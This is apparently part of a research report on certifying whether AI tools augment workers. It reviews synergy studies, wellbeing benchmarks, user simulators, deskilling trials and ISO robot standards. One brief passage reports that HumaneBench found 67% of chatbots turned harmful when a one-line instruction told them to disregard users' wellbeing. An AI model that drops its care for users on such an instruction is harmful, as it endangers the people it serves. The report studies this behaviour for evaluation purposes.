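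Riedl and Weidmann applied a similar analysis to an older experiment in which 1,621 participants judged the sentiment of texts or answered logical reasoning questions. Some of them saw an AI's answer and explanation but couldn't reply to it. Compared with people who had no AI, they did better where the AI was right but worse on every question where it was wrong. They achieved only 21% to 38% of the improvement they would have made by always choosing the right answer when either they or the AI had it.

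The original experiment found that people with AI beat both people alone and the AI alone. According to the reanalysis, this result should carry over to new, similar questions in the two sentiment tasks, but not in logical reasoning. A certifier who tested only the original logic questions would have found synergy that might not appear with new ones.

The researchers attribute the contrast to conversation, which is plausible because someone who doubts an answer can ask about it. But the two experiments also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems, so the comparison can't establish the cause. A better test would give everyone the same model and questions but let only half of them reply to the model.

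People whose prompts took account of what the AI knew also did better when working with it, but not when working alone. Riedl and Weidmann interpret this as theory of mind, the ability to reason about what someone else knows and intends. They acknowledge that a clear prompt might get a better answer whether or not its writer had thought about the AI's knowledge. Either way, a certificate that describes users only by their job and experience may leave out a skill that affects the result, so two support desks with equally experienced agents could get different gains from the same tool.

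### Benchmarks of helpful behaviour

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers test whether a system behaves in ways that should help its users. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests six behaviours that it associates with human agency, which it defines as a person's capacity to shape their future through action. The behaviours are asking clarifying questions, avoiding value manipulation, correcting misinformation, leaving important decisions to the user, encouraging learning and maintaining social boundaries.

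One language model writes 500 test messages for each behaviour, and another marks the replies. In one test of whether models encourage learning, a student asks for guidance on a statistics problem without a direct explanation. The reply starts with ten points and loses seven for giving away the answer and four for asking no guiding questions, with a minimum score of zero. Across 25 models, the average score for encouraging learning was 33.5%. Models typically explained the method in detail and then gave the answer.

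These scores describe the system and can be measured without users, so they could in principle support a product certificate. But they may not hold when the model or the message changes. On maintaining social boundaries, Claude 3.5 models scored about 90%, while the Claude 4 models that followed scored between 12% and 24%. One version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 67% for asking clarifying questions, but its score dropped after almost any addition to the message, such as a word limit, and deployers routinely add such instructions.

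The behaviour may also not help. An experienced support agent may prefer a quick draft to a clarifying question. Sturgeon and colleagues raise this kind of objection, and when they had 468 people rate some of the replies, the raters often disagreed. Sturgeon and colleagues call for randomised trials of whether the behaviours have the expected effects. They also discourage treating the scores as a leaderboard or as a target for developers, and a certificate with a pass mark would make the scores a target.

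Building Humane Technology, which Rumage (2025) describes as a public benefit corporation founded in 2024, designed HumaneBench to test whether chatbots protect users' wellbeing. ContentGrip's *Do your AI tools protect users?* reports that the company aims to create a certification system for consumers, similar to "non-toxic" labels on products. The developers gave 15 models 800 prompts on subjects such as body image and relationship stress, according to Digital Watch's *New benchmark tests chatbot impact on well-being*. They tested each model with its default settings, with an instruction to prioritize humane principles, and with an instruction to disregard the user's wellbeing.

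ForkLog's *GPT-5 passes human well-being test, Grok 4 fails* reports that the models behaved acceptably in their normal state, but 67% became harmful when told to ignore human interests. Only four kept their good behaviour under pressure. A certifier can use this result to identify which models a deployer could make harmful with a one-sentence instruction. A label based only on normal behaviour would rate most of the others the same as those four.

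HumaneBench evaluates single replies. Its developer says in *The measurement problem we can't ignore* that judging whether a chatbot fosters dependence requires methods that track behaviour over time. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) come slightly closer to this in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, which uses six-turn conversations. They tested ten models on 809 measures of helpful or harmful behaviour in 48,540 conversations with simulated adults and teenagers, or six conversations per measure for each model.

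The models showed the desired helpful behaviours in 68.7% of evaluations and avoided the harmful ones in 53.1%. A language model did the grading, and its verdict matched the majority view of human experts in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. The MIT Media Lab, which helped lead the project, presents the results as an "AI Nutrition Label" and reports that the models were most often weak at supporting users' learning and agency.

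The project's comparison to nutrition labels is a good one. A cereal label lists how much sugar the cereal contains, but not how it affects the person who eats it. Doctors can connect the two because other researchers have studied what sugar does to people. Much of the equivalent research on guiding questions and similar habits has yet to be done, especially on their effects at work.

### Simulated users

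ImpactBench depends on language models that simulate users. If these simulations were accurate, a certifier could run thousands of trials overnight and repeat them after every update.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 simulators with 451 real people. Both played customers who wanted an AI agent's help with tasks such as changing a flight or returning a purchase. The researchers scored each simulator from 0 to 100 on how closely it matched people's behaviour, success and ratings. The best simulator scored 76.0, while different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

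The simulated customers were too cooperative. They gave all their details at the start, and when the agent made a mistake, they tended to adjust quietly where a person would object. This made the AI agent look more successful than it was with people. Simulated customers also gave it better ratings than people did. Using a more capable model as the simulator did not reliably make it more realistic.

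Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. That is larger than the 8-point difference in uplift between GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B. The simulated customers also represented some groups worse than others, particularly speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

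A simulator used to measure augmentation also has to reproduce how people rely on advice. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, compared language models playing the user with people in an earlier experiment, who saw the start of an AI's answer and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. In college maths, people relied on the AI 90% of the time when it sounded certain and 15% when it sounded unsure. One small model playing the user never relied on the AI, while another relied on it 83% of the time even when it sounded unsure.

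The most accurate simulator was off by 22.5 points on average. Its estimates of how reliance differed between subjects were off by an average of 8.3 points, a larger error than the 4.6 points from assuming that the subject made no difference. The study was small, and it used older open models, so newer ones may do better.

Training a simulator on real conversations helps. Chang and colleagues measured how well simulated users predicted which questions real people would get right with GPT-4o. The correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.63 after they trained the simulator on part of their data. Before training, the simulator predicted people's results less well than GPT-4o's own score on the same questions, because it didn't make the mistakes people make. But a certifier would need a trial with people to train the simulator, and probably another to check it when the product or its users changed.

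These simulators played customers and quiz-takers. A simulated support agent would also have to hurry, get tired and press the approval button without reading.

### Why solo scores are a poor substitute

The easiest test is to score the system alone and assume that better systems help people more. *ChatBench* is good evidence against relying on this test, because Chang and colleagues gave the same questions to the models alone, to people alone and to people using the models.

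For individual questions, the correlation between a model's solo accuracy and the accuracy of people who used it directly was 0.45. It would have been about 0.9 if the conversations had worked like the solo test. The correlation with how much people improved was lower, at 0.26. A formula that used both the person-alone and AI-alone scores did better, at 0.63, but left most of the variation unexplained.

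Much of the trouble came from how people asked their questions. Only 34% of conversations followed the pattern assumed in benchmark testing, where the user enters the question almost word for word, the model answers and the user accepts the answer. Chang and colleagues examined more than 300 conversations in which people ended up with a wrong answer even though GPT-4o had answered the question correctly in all 50 attempts when tested alone. GPT-4o gave the right answer in only 36% of these conversations. In the rest, it was wrong or gave no clear answer, often because the user had asked a slightly different question or left out a necessary detail.

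A model's solo score also depends on how the tester asks the questions. The models' accuracy differed from that of people using them by an average of 21 points when the models could reply only with a letter, and by 10 points when they could answer freely.

Whether a team shows synergy can depend on how the AI's solo score is measured. Riedl and Weidmann put GPT-4o's solo accuracy at 71% and report that people using it did better. Chang and colleagues let GPT-4o answer freely when it was tested alone, and found that people using it did worse than the model alone on 57% of questions and better on only 15%. Both papers draw on the same experiment, so the different baselines probably explain the different results. A provider seeking a synergy certificate would therefore have a reason to prefer a solo test on which its system scores badly, since a low score is easier for a team to beat.

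### A baseline that moves

A better model can raise uplift while making synergy rarer. The two models in *ChatBench* show how this can happen.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Average uplift | 16 points | 24 points |
| Questions where people with AI beat the AI alone | 44% | 15% |
| Questions where people with AI did worse than the AI alone | 39% | 57% |

People who used the stronger model probably gained more over working alone, but they added less to what the model could do without them. This result comes from comparing two products at one time, not one product before and after an upgrade, but it agrees with the meta-analysis, in which uplift was larger where the AI alone was stronger than the person.

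This is partly because accuracy can't exceed 100%. If an AI alone is right 71% of the time, synergy can add at most 29 percentage points, and if it is right 98% of the time, at most two.

Synergy also becomes harder to detect as the AI becomes more accurate. Suppose people correct half of the AI's mistakes. If the AI is 71% accurate, a tester would need about 120 answers from the AI alone and 120 from people working with it to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, assuming the answers are independent. If the AI is 98% accurate, the tester would need about 2,300 of each, nearly twenty times as many.

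Published evidence always lags behind the products. Vaccaro and colleagues include only peer-reviewed experiments, which take time to run and publish. Their extracting agent uses GPT-6 Astra, but the models in the studies are often several generations older. The average synergy of −0.35 may be too optimistic for tasks where models have since overtaken people. But newer models might create synergy for the first time in tasks where earlier ones were too weak to contribute anything.

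A certificate for either property should therefore have an expiry date. A synergy certificate also gives the provider a reason to hold back a better model, because an upgrade can make the tool lose the certificate. If the provider did so, the broadband company's customers would get more wrong answers.

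## Whether users keep their skills

Researchers measure uplift and synergy while people still have the system. An agent who resolves nine complaints an hour with the support tool might resolve seven without it, the same as before they started using it, or only five. If augmentation means that people gain or keep skill, a tester has to take the tool away to find out which.

### Losing a skill, never acquiring it and learning it faster

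Deskilling is the loss of a skill through disuse. A support agent who has worked out refunds for ten years may become slower and less accurate after a year of approving AI drafts. A new recruit may never acquire the skill. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* argues that this is the more awkward problem, because companies are already hiring fewer of the people it affects.

A system can also speed up learning. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) gave 274 people maths problems with hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors or no hints. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without hints, but the ChatGPT and tutor groups did not differ significantly.

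An agent who handles nine complaints an hour with the tool could fit any of these outcomes, because the tool may be supplying whatever the agent lacks. To detect deskilling, a tester has to know how good people were before they had the tool. For recruits, the tester has to know how much they would have learned without it.

### How an unaided retest works

In an unaided retest, everyone first takes a test without the system. The tester then assigns people at random to work with the system or without it. After an agreed period, the tester takes the system away and gives both groups the same new test. The effect on skill is the difference between the groups' final scores.

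Suppose recruits at the broadband company average 40% on a billing test when they start. Six months later, those with the tool average 60% and those without it average 70%. If the company tested only the tool's users, it would report a 20-point gain in skill. Comparing them with the control group shows that they gained 10 points less than they would have without the tool, although none of them lost any skill.

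The retest also needs supervision, because people cheat. Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran four pilots for *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study of programmers. In the first pilot, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25% did, despite stricter warnings. The researchers moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. Undetected cheating would make a harmful system look safer, since the two groups would be working in much the same way. Support agents who thought their jobs depended on the result would have a stronger motive to cheat than these volunteers.

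### One model with two sets of instructions

The clearest evidence that skill depends on configuration comes from *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), which reports a randomised trial with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. Each class had four 90-minute maths sessions, together covering about 15% of the term's curriculum. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practised problems and then sat an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

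The classes differed only in the practice period. Some students had only their textbook and notes. Others also had a laptop with one of two tutors, GPT Base or GPT Tutor, both of which used GPT-4 in the same chat window. According to the trial's working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, the instructions for GPT Base contained the current problem and told the model to act as a tutor and help the student solve it. The instructions for GPT Tutor added the correct solution, common mistakes and teachers' advice on how to respond to those mistakes. They also told the model to give hints without revealing the answer. Students could not see either set of instructions.

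| | No AI | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice score | 28% | 42% | 65% |
| Unaided exam score | 32% | 27% | 32% |

GPT Base raised practice scores by about half and lowered exam scores by about a sixth. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores and left exam scores almost unchanged. Anyone who saw only the practice scores would have concluded that both tutors were much better for students than a textbook.

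The students misjudged how much they had learned. Those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less than the others, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better on the exam, but they hadn't. This is a reason to be cautious about surveys like Anthropic's, in which users judged how much they were learning.

Bastani and colleagues think GPT Base's mistakes are a less likely cause of the harm than how students used it. They suspect students treated the tutor as a crutch and skipped the thinking that practice requires. GPT Base was right only 51% of the time when the researchers asked it for the answers to the practice problems. If these mistakes had caused the harm, students should have done worst on exam problems whose practice versions it tended to get wrong. There was no clear sign of this for errors of logic, which were by far the more common kind.

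The two sets of instructions differed in more than one way, so the trial cannot show whether a single line asking for hints would have been enough. Teachers had written the solutions and the lists of mistakes for every practice problem, which a broadband company could hardly do for every complaint.

Even so, both tutors used the same model and chat window, in the same school and with the same exam, and only one reduced what students could do alone. A certificate that named only GPT-4 would have covered both tutors. It would also have to specify the tutor's instructions, which a deployer can rewrite after the test.

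### Experiments with adults

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on fractions and one on reading comprehension, with 1,222 American adults recruited online. Each experiment took about 13 to 15 minutes. People worked through a series of problems with or without an AI assistant, and then everyone did three more alone. They could skip any problem, and wrong answers carried no penalty, so the researchers treated skipping as a sign that people had stopped trying. In the fractions experiments, the assistant, GPT-5, had the correct solution to each problem in its instructions, so errors by the assistant cannot explain the results.

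| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, no AI before | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, no AI before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The people who had used AI solved significantly fewer problems in all three experiments. They also skipped more problems, but in the second experiment that difference could easily be due to chance.

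The control group had just practised on about a dozen problems, while many of those with the assistant had let it do the work. This difference in practice is a more plausible explanation than deskilling, since adults don't forget how to subtract fractions in ten minutes. In the second experiment, 61% of those with the assistant said they had mainly asked for answers. Working alone afterwards, they solved 65% of the problems, against 76% for those who had mainly asked for hints. But people chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked for answers may have cared less about the task from the start.

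One way around this problem is to vary how many points people lose for using help. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) did this in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, with logic puzzles in which people ordered six objects using five rules. The 124 people in the analysis solved puzzles alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes under one of three conditions, then alone again. One group had no help. The other two could request hints from a simulated AI, each of which revealed where one object belonged. Solving a puzzle earned one point, and each hint took away 0.1 points in one group and 0.18 in the other.

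The researchers assigned the price of hints at random, so differences between the three groups are evidence of cause and effect, but the differences were mostly weak. People with cheap hints bought 6.7 hints on average and people with expensive hints bought 3.3, but individuals varied so much that chance could explain the gap. In the final round, all three groups were about equally accurate. The cheap-hint group took 112 seconds a puzzle, compared with 87 for the expensive-hint group and 92 for the group without help.

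The study's more striking results are correlations. People who had bought hints went on to place 3.4 objects correctly per minute, compared with 3.9 for people who hadn't. After adjusting for starting ability, people who spent a larger share of their time working alone before asking for help improved more, while the number of hints they bought was not linked to improvement. This fits the idea that thinking first protects learning, but people who keep trying before they ask may also be more determined learners.

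Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, changed how people used an assistant without restricting it. In August 2026 they had 704 British adults practise ten fraction problems and then take a six-problem test alone. The assistant offered guidance by default and gave a complete answer only to people who explicitly asked for one. After each problem, some people also saw a short message describing how they had used the assistant, what that meant for their practice and what to watch for in their understanding.

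The messages roughly halved the odds that someone would ask for a complete answer. They also raised the average test score to about 65%, from about 60% among people who had the assistant without them. A scheme that awarded fewer points for answers obtained with more help had no detectable effect. The improvement in scores is evidence that how people use an assistant affects what they can do afterwards, and it is better evidence than the correlations because the researchers assigned the messages at random.

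People who had the plain assistant, without the messages or the points scheme, averaged 62%, and people with no AI averaged 65%. With about 140 people in each group, a difference that small could easily be chance. The difference may be smaller than in the earlier fraction experiments because only 39% of people with the plain assistant ever asked for a complete answer.

Shen and Tamkin's main study is closer to learning at work. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python code library that none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant, based on GPT-4o, that could write all the code if asked. This group did not complete the tasks significantly faster. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, and the AI group averaged 50% while the other group averaged 67% (InfoQ, 2026).

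The largest gap was in finding and explaining errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them. Four people who left all the coding to the assistant averaged 39% on the quiz. Seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%, and two who had it write the code and then questioned it about the result averaged 86%. These groups were tiny and people chose their own approach, so the averages are useful mainly as ideas to test in a larger trial. The overall gap is stronger evidence, but it concerns a skill the programmers failed to acquire rather than one they lost.

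### Longer trials and the colonoscopy dispute

In all these experiments, people took the final test almost immediately after using AI. In a school trial from March 2026, students took it about a week later. The trial, described in *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026), included more than 6,000 middle-school students in Tennessee who used a maths practice program. Half had an AI tutor designed to avoid giving direct answers. Some students also had to answer three questions in a row correctly before they could move on.

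Among students with the three-in-a-row rule, those with the AI tutor scored about three percentage points higher a week later on the first type of exercise they had practised. The result was marginally significant, but the gain was about as large as the effect of the practice. Every student had the videos, feedback and worked solutions, so the AI was the only difference between the groups. The result suggests that a system can improve skill, at least modestly, if people cannot progress by letting it do the work.

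The best-known evidence of deskilling among professionals comes from colonoscopy. A doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. An AI aid marks suspicious areas on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that experienced Polish doctors performed without AI, before and after their clinics began using it routinely. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of procedures before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648), according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026).

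Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) summarise the published criticisms in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*. The study was observational, covered only nineteen doctors and had no control group of doctors who never used AI. The patients in the before and after groups differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find. The researchers did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so the doctors may have been hurrying. Two related measures, the number of adenomas per procedure and the detection of advanced growths, did not fall significantly, which would be odd if the doctors had lost skill. The drop is worrying enough to justify a proper trial, but the study doesn't establish that AI caused it.

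A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after their use of an AI aid. It measured the share of procedures in which a doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
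|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change from before to after in either group. Individually, six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed the same.

The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some patients while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once doctors go back to working without AI. If so, the risk to a hospital would be greatest when the system first fails and lower after a month without it.

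But the Norwegian trial had no control group either. The inexperienced doctors' final procedures came, on average, 17 months after their first ones. Trainees might well improve over that time without AI, so an unchanged score could mean they learned less than they would have without it. The results are also imprecise. Converted back into percentages, the adjusted range for the experienced doctors extends to a loss of about 5 points, not much smaller than the 6-point drop in Poland.

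### What a pass mark would cost

Finding no statistically significant loss of skill is a poor standard for certification, because the easiest way to meet it is to test very few people. A certifier should instead set the largest loss it will tolerate and require evidence that the true loss is smaller. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test.

Suppose 70% of support agents who have never used the tool can pass a billing test, and the certifier will tolerate a pass rate up to 5 points lower among agents who have used it. The tool is certified only if the whole 95% margin of error lies above a 5-point loss. A tool that really costs users 5 points then has only a 2.5% chance of passing. The certifier also wants a harmless tool to pass 80% of the time. The number of agents needed in each group is:

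n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the pass rate, 0.7, and d is the tolerated loss, 0.05. The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 2.5% and the 80%. The formula gives about 1,320 agents in each group, or 2,640 in total. Doubling the tolerated loss to 10 points cuts the number to a quarter, about 330 in each group.

These numbers apply only if the tool does no harm. If it actually causes users to lose 2 points, which the certifier would accept, the test has to distinguish a loss of 2 points from a loss of 5, and that takes many more people.

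| Tolerated loss | Agents per group if the true loss is zero | Agents per group if the true loss is 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,320 | 3,730 |
| 10 points | 330 | 525 |

Few deployers could run such a test alone. With its trial's forty agents split into two groups, the broadband company could rule out only a loss of about 40 points or more. A provider could recruit agents from many companies, but it would probably have to assign whole teams to work with or without the tool, since colleagues share advice and screens. If teams have ten agents and 5% of the variation in results is between teams, the number of agents needed rises from 1,320 to about 1,910.

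The cost of a test depends mostly on whose skill it measures. Shen and Tamkin paid each programmer $150 for a session of about an hour. At that rate, fees would be $396,000 for 2,640 people and $99,000 for 660. Liu and colleagues paid each person $3.40 for 15 minutes of work on fractions, so the 2,640-person test would cost about $9,000 at their rate. In a workplace, the fees might be less of an obstacle than persuading an employer to leave half its staff without the tool for a year.

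A tester would need fewer people if they compared average scores instead of pass rates. Pass rates discard information, since someone who just misses the mark counts the same as someone who knows nothing. If scores vary about as much as they did in the Turkish exam, with a standard deviation of 28 points, ruling out a 5-point fall in the average would take about 490 people per group. Adjusting for scores on a test at the start would reduce that to about 250 per group, if those scores have a correlation of 0.7 with final scores.

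The Turkish trial was large enough to apply such a test. Its published margins of error put GPT Tutor's effect on exam scores between a loss of 3 points and a gain of 2, so GPT Tutor would have passed if the limit were a 5-point loss. GPT Base would have failed, because its effect was between a loss of 10 points and a loss of 1. That limit would have been generous, though, since students without AI averaged only 32%, and 5 points is almost a sixth of that.

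### When to test, what to test and who is left

A certifier has to decide how long people use the system and how long they go without it before the test. Ten minutes of use can show that people missed some practice, but not whether a skill fades over a year. In the fraction experiments, the test came immediately after the assistant disappeared without warning, and some people may have skipped problems out of annoyance. Waiting a month avoids that, but people who work unaided in the meantime may recover the skill. To find out whether agents could cope with an outage, the certifier should test immediately. A delay of weeks or months is more informative about whether recruits are learning a trade.

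The result can also depend on which skill is tested. Margondai and colleagues cite research finding that automation has left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. A test of manual flying would have missed that decline. Shen and Tamkin tested debugging, reading and understanding code, and left out code-writing because a programmer can easily correct small mistakes with AI or a web search. For the support tool, an equivalent test would ask agents to find the refund that the company doesn't owe, since that skill matters more than how fast they can type a letter.

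The tool's designer should not know the exact retest questions in advance. The Turkish students practised problems very like those in their exam, which is reasonable in a school. But a provider that gave users similar practice could prepare them for the retest while their other skills declined.

Excluding participants can distort even a randomised trial. In the first fraction experiment, Liu and colleagues excluded people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems. That removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 with AI, because the assistant could solve the problems for people who couldn't. The control group therefore lost its weakest people, while the AI group kept them. The second experiment based exclusions on a test taken before anyone had AI, and the gap in later scores was 6 points, compared with 17 in the first.

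The same thing could happen at a support desk even if nobody is excluded. Suppose two groups each have 100 agents, 60 of whom could pass the retest. One group has the tool, which makes the job manageable for weaker agents, so everyone stays. In the other group, 20 of the weakest agents, who would all have failed, resign. The pass rate is now 60% with the tool and 75% without it, a 15-point gap even though the tool made nobody less skilled. A tester can reduce this problem by testing people as they leave. If some refuse, the tester can calculate the result twice, once as if they had all passed and once as if they had all failed, and see whether the verdict changes.

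### Skills that may not be worth keeping

Losing some skills does little harm. Few offices now hire accountants for their speed at long division, for example, and a certifier that required every new tool to preserve every old skill might have rejected the calculator. Margondai and colleagues cite reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculators improved students' ability to calculate and solve problems. They also cite an analysis of 57 studies, covering more than 400,000 older adults, in which people who used more technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment, although healthier people may also be more likely to use technology.

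Generative AI might differ from calculators because it can take over the reasoning as well as the arithmetic, but Margondai and colleagues regard this as a hypothesis with limited support so far. Liu and colleagues make a narrower point about learners, that a child who never understands fractions will struggle with algebra even though a calculator can add them. That is a good reason to keep teaching fractions at school, but it doesn't necessarily mean a 50-year-old support agent needs to practise them.

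The strongest reason to preserve a skill at work is that someone has to catch the system's errors. If the tool credits a customer with £200 they aren't owed, an agent who no longer understands the billing rules will probably approve it, so requiring human approval wouldn't prevent the error. Shen and Tamkin chose their quiz questions with catching errors in mind, and the large gap in debugging scores suggests that beginners who rely on AI may fail to learn the skill they most need to supervise it.

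This argument covers fewer skills than it first appears to, because checking a letter is different from writing one. A certifier could test how well agents check letters by giving them twenty drafts, five with a wrong refund, and comparing how many mistakes the tool's users and the control group find. If the tool's users find as many, the company can probably accept that they now write more slowly.

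The case for keeping the skill also depends on how well people check the tool's drafts. If the tool makes a mistake in one of every thousand drafts, and a second program catches nine out of ten of those mistakes while agents catch half, the company would do better to buy the program. It would then need people with billing knowledge mainly during outages and for complaints unlike any the tool has handled. A few well-trained agents might be enough for that, and the rest could stop maintaining the skill.

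## Why robot safety standards certify the application and not the robot

Factories had to decide what to certify before offices did, because robot makers have long sold certain arms as "collaborative robots", or cobots. Unlike the original passive cobot, these arms have motors, so they can hit or trap someone working beside them. In February 2025 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) dropped the term "collaborative robot" when it published a revision of ISO 10218, its safety standard for industrial robots. ISO (2025) explains in the introduction to Part 2 that "only the application can be developed, verified, and validated as a collaborative application". Verifying a design means checking it against written requirements, and validating it means checking that it suits its intended use.

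### What the application includes

The standard defines a robot as the arm with its controls and the means of programming it. A robot system also includes the tool on the end of the arm, such as a gripper, and any equipment the tool needs. A robot application adds the workpieces, the program for the task and the supporting machinery.

The definition is this wide because the same arm can be safe in one job and dangerous in another. The size of the load is a poor guide to the danger. In ISO's example, a small hot metal bolt is more dangerous than a large box of paper tissues. The path matters too, since an arm may be acceptable if it swings past a worker's knees but not if it swings past the face. In Packaging News, Rosanne Jessop of the safety firm Pilz makes a similar point about surroundings, noting that a company can put the same robot in a fenced cell or in an open space near people.

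The revision changed the wording more than the engineering. Roberta Nelson Shea, who led the ISO working group and works for the cobot maker Universal Robots, describes the biggest change as stating outright what careful readers could already infer from the 2011 edition (Nelson Shea, 2025, *Warning! Explicit Content*). ISO had already called for a risk assessment of the workplace as well as the robot system in ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification that still used the term "collaborative robots". The new edition of ISO 10218 includes most of that specification. The old name is still used in the market, where Manufacturing Dive reports an estimate of nearly 150,000 cobots shipped in 2025.

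### Two ways to protect a worker

Speed and separation monitoring keeps the robot and the worker apart while the robot is moving. Sensors track the worker, and the robot slows down or stops before the gap becomes too small. ISO calls the smallest permissible gap the protective separation distance. In simplified form, it is:

S = v × t + d + c

Here v is the worker's speed towards the robot, t is the time the robot takes to react and stop, d is how far the robot travels in that time, and c is an allowance for measurement error. If a worker walks at 1.6 metres per second, the robot stops in 0.5 seconds after moving 0.3 metres, and c is 0.1 metres, the gap must be at least 1.2 metres. With a heavier workpiece, the same arm might need 0.8 seconds and 0.5 metres to stop, and the gap would have to be about 1.9 metres.

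Power and force limiting allows contact but restricts how hard it can be. Each part of the body has two limits, one for force and one for pressure, which is force divided by the area it falls on. *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), from the German accident insurers' association (DGUV), lists the values that ISO adopted in the 2016 specification. The table gives some of the limits for a body part that the robot has clamped against something. A force of 140 newtons (N) is roughly the weight of 14 kilograms.

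| Body region | Force limit (N) | Pressure limit (N/cm²) |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 | 110 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 140 |
| Skull and forehead | 130 | 110 to 130 |
| Chest | 140 | 120 to 170 |
| Hands and fingers | 140 | 190 to 300 |
| Thighs and knees | 220 | 220 to 250 |

Both limits double when the contact is brief and the body part can recoil, except on the skull, forehead and face. DGUV advises designers to prevent any contact with the head if possible, and never to allow contact with the eyes or larynx.

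### Where the limits came from

The pressure limits come from an experiment in Mainz that finished in 2014. According to DGUV, researchers tested 100 healthy people aged 18 to 66, including 40 metalworkers, at 29 places on the body. A machine pressed on each place to find the pressure at which the person began to feel pain. Each limit is the third quartile of the results, so about three quarters of the participants began to feel pain at or below that pressure.

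The force limits have weaker support. They come from a review of 180 published sources and are meant to prevent even minor injuries. Fraunhofer IFF, a German research institute, points out that nobody had verified the literature-based limits in human experiments, and it has proposed new ones based on tests with more than 100 people.

Later experiments only partly agree with the specification. In *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, pain began below the specification's limits, but people reached the most pain they could bear above them, and very few who reached that point had even minor bruising. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* reports that the pain threshold is typically about twice as high for an impact as for pinching, which fits the specification's doubling of its limits for brief knocks.

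ISO expected its 2016 values to change. In the 2025 edition, the annex on contact limits is informative (it offers guidance), while the annex on separation distance is normative (it sets requirements). The contact limits are therefore less exact than they look, and setting them required choosing whether to prevent pain or injury, and in how many people.

### The same arm with a sharper part

To check an application against the limits, an inspector fixes a measuring device where the robot might trap or strike someone, then runs the robot into it. In the device, a spring imitates the stiffness of the body part, a sensor records the force, and a film records the pressure. Compressing the spring by a millimetre takes 75 N for a hand and 10 N for the abdomen.

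The inspector can't rely on a slow program to keep the force down unless a safety function guarantees the speed. Otherwise, the inspector has to assume the fastest movement possible. The application fails if either the force or the pressure is over its limit.

Suppose a robot arm at a car parts factory could trap the back of a worker's hand against a bench. The arm has a padded gripper, and an inspector measures a force of 120 N spread over 4 square centimetres. The factory then replaces the gripper with one that holds a metal bracket, whose exposed edge touches only 0.4 square centimetres of the hand. The program and speed stay the same.

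| | Padded gripper | Metal bracket | Limit for the back of the hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | 120 N | 120 N | 140 N |
| Contact area | 4 cm² | 0.4 cm² | None |
| Average pressure | 30 N/cm² | 300 N/cm² | 190 N/cm² |
| Result | Pass | Fail | |

The bracket meets the force limit but exceeds the pressure limit. It would probably do worse in a real test, because the pressure limit applies to the highest pressure anywhere on the contact area, not the average. Removing the padding would probably also raise the force, since padding softens the collision.

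DGUV's usual remedy is to lower the robot's force setting and speed first, then change the shape of the parts if that isn't enough. With this bracket, the force would have to drop to 76 N or less (190 × 0.4). Alternatively, the factory could cover the edge to spread the force over a larger area. The arm is identical in both tests, so a certificate for the arm alone would have covered both the bracket and the padding.

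### What the manufacturer and the integrator each answer for

Part 1 of ISO's *Robotics* standard (2025) covers the manufacturer's work and treats a robot on its own as "partly completed machinery". Part 2 covers the work of the integrator, the company that builds the robot into a working installation.

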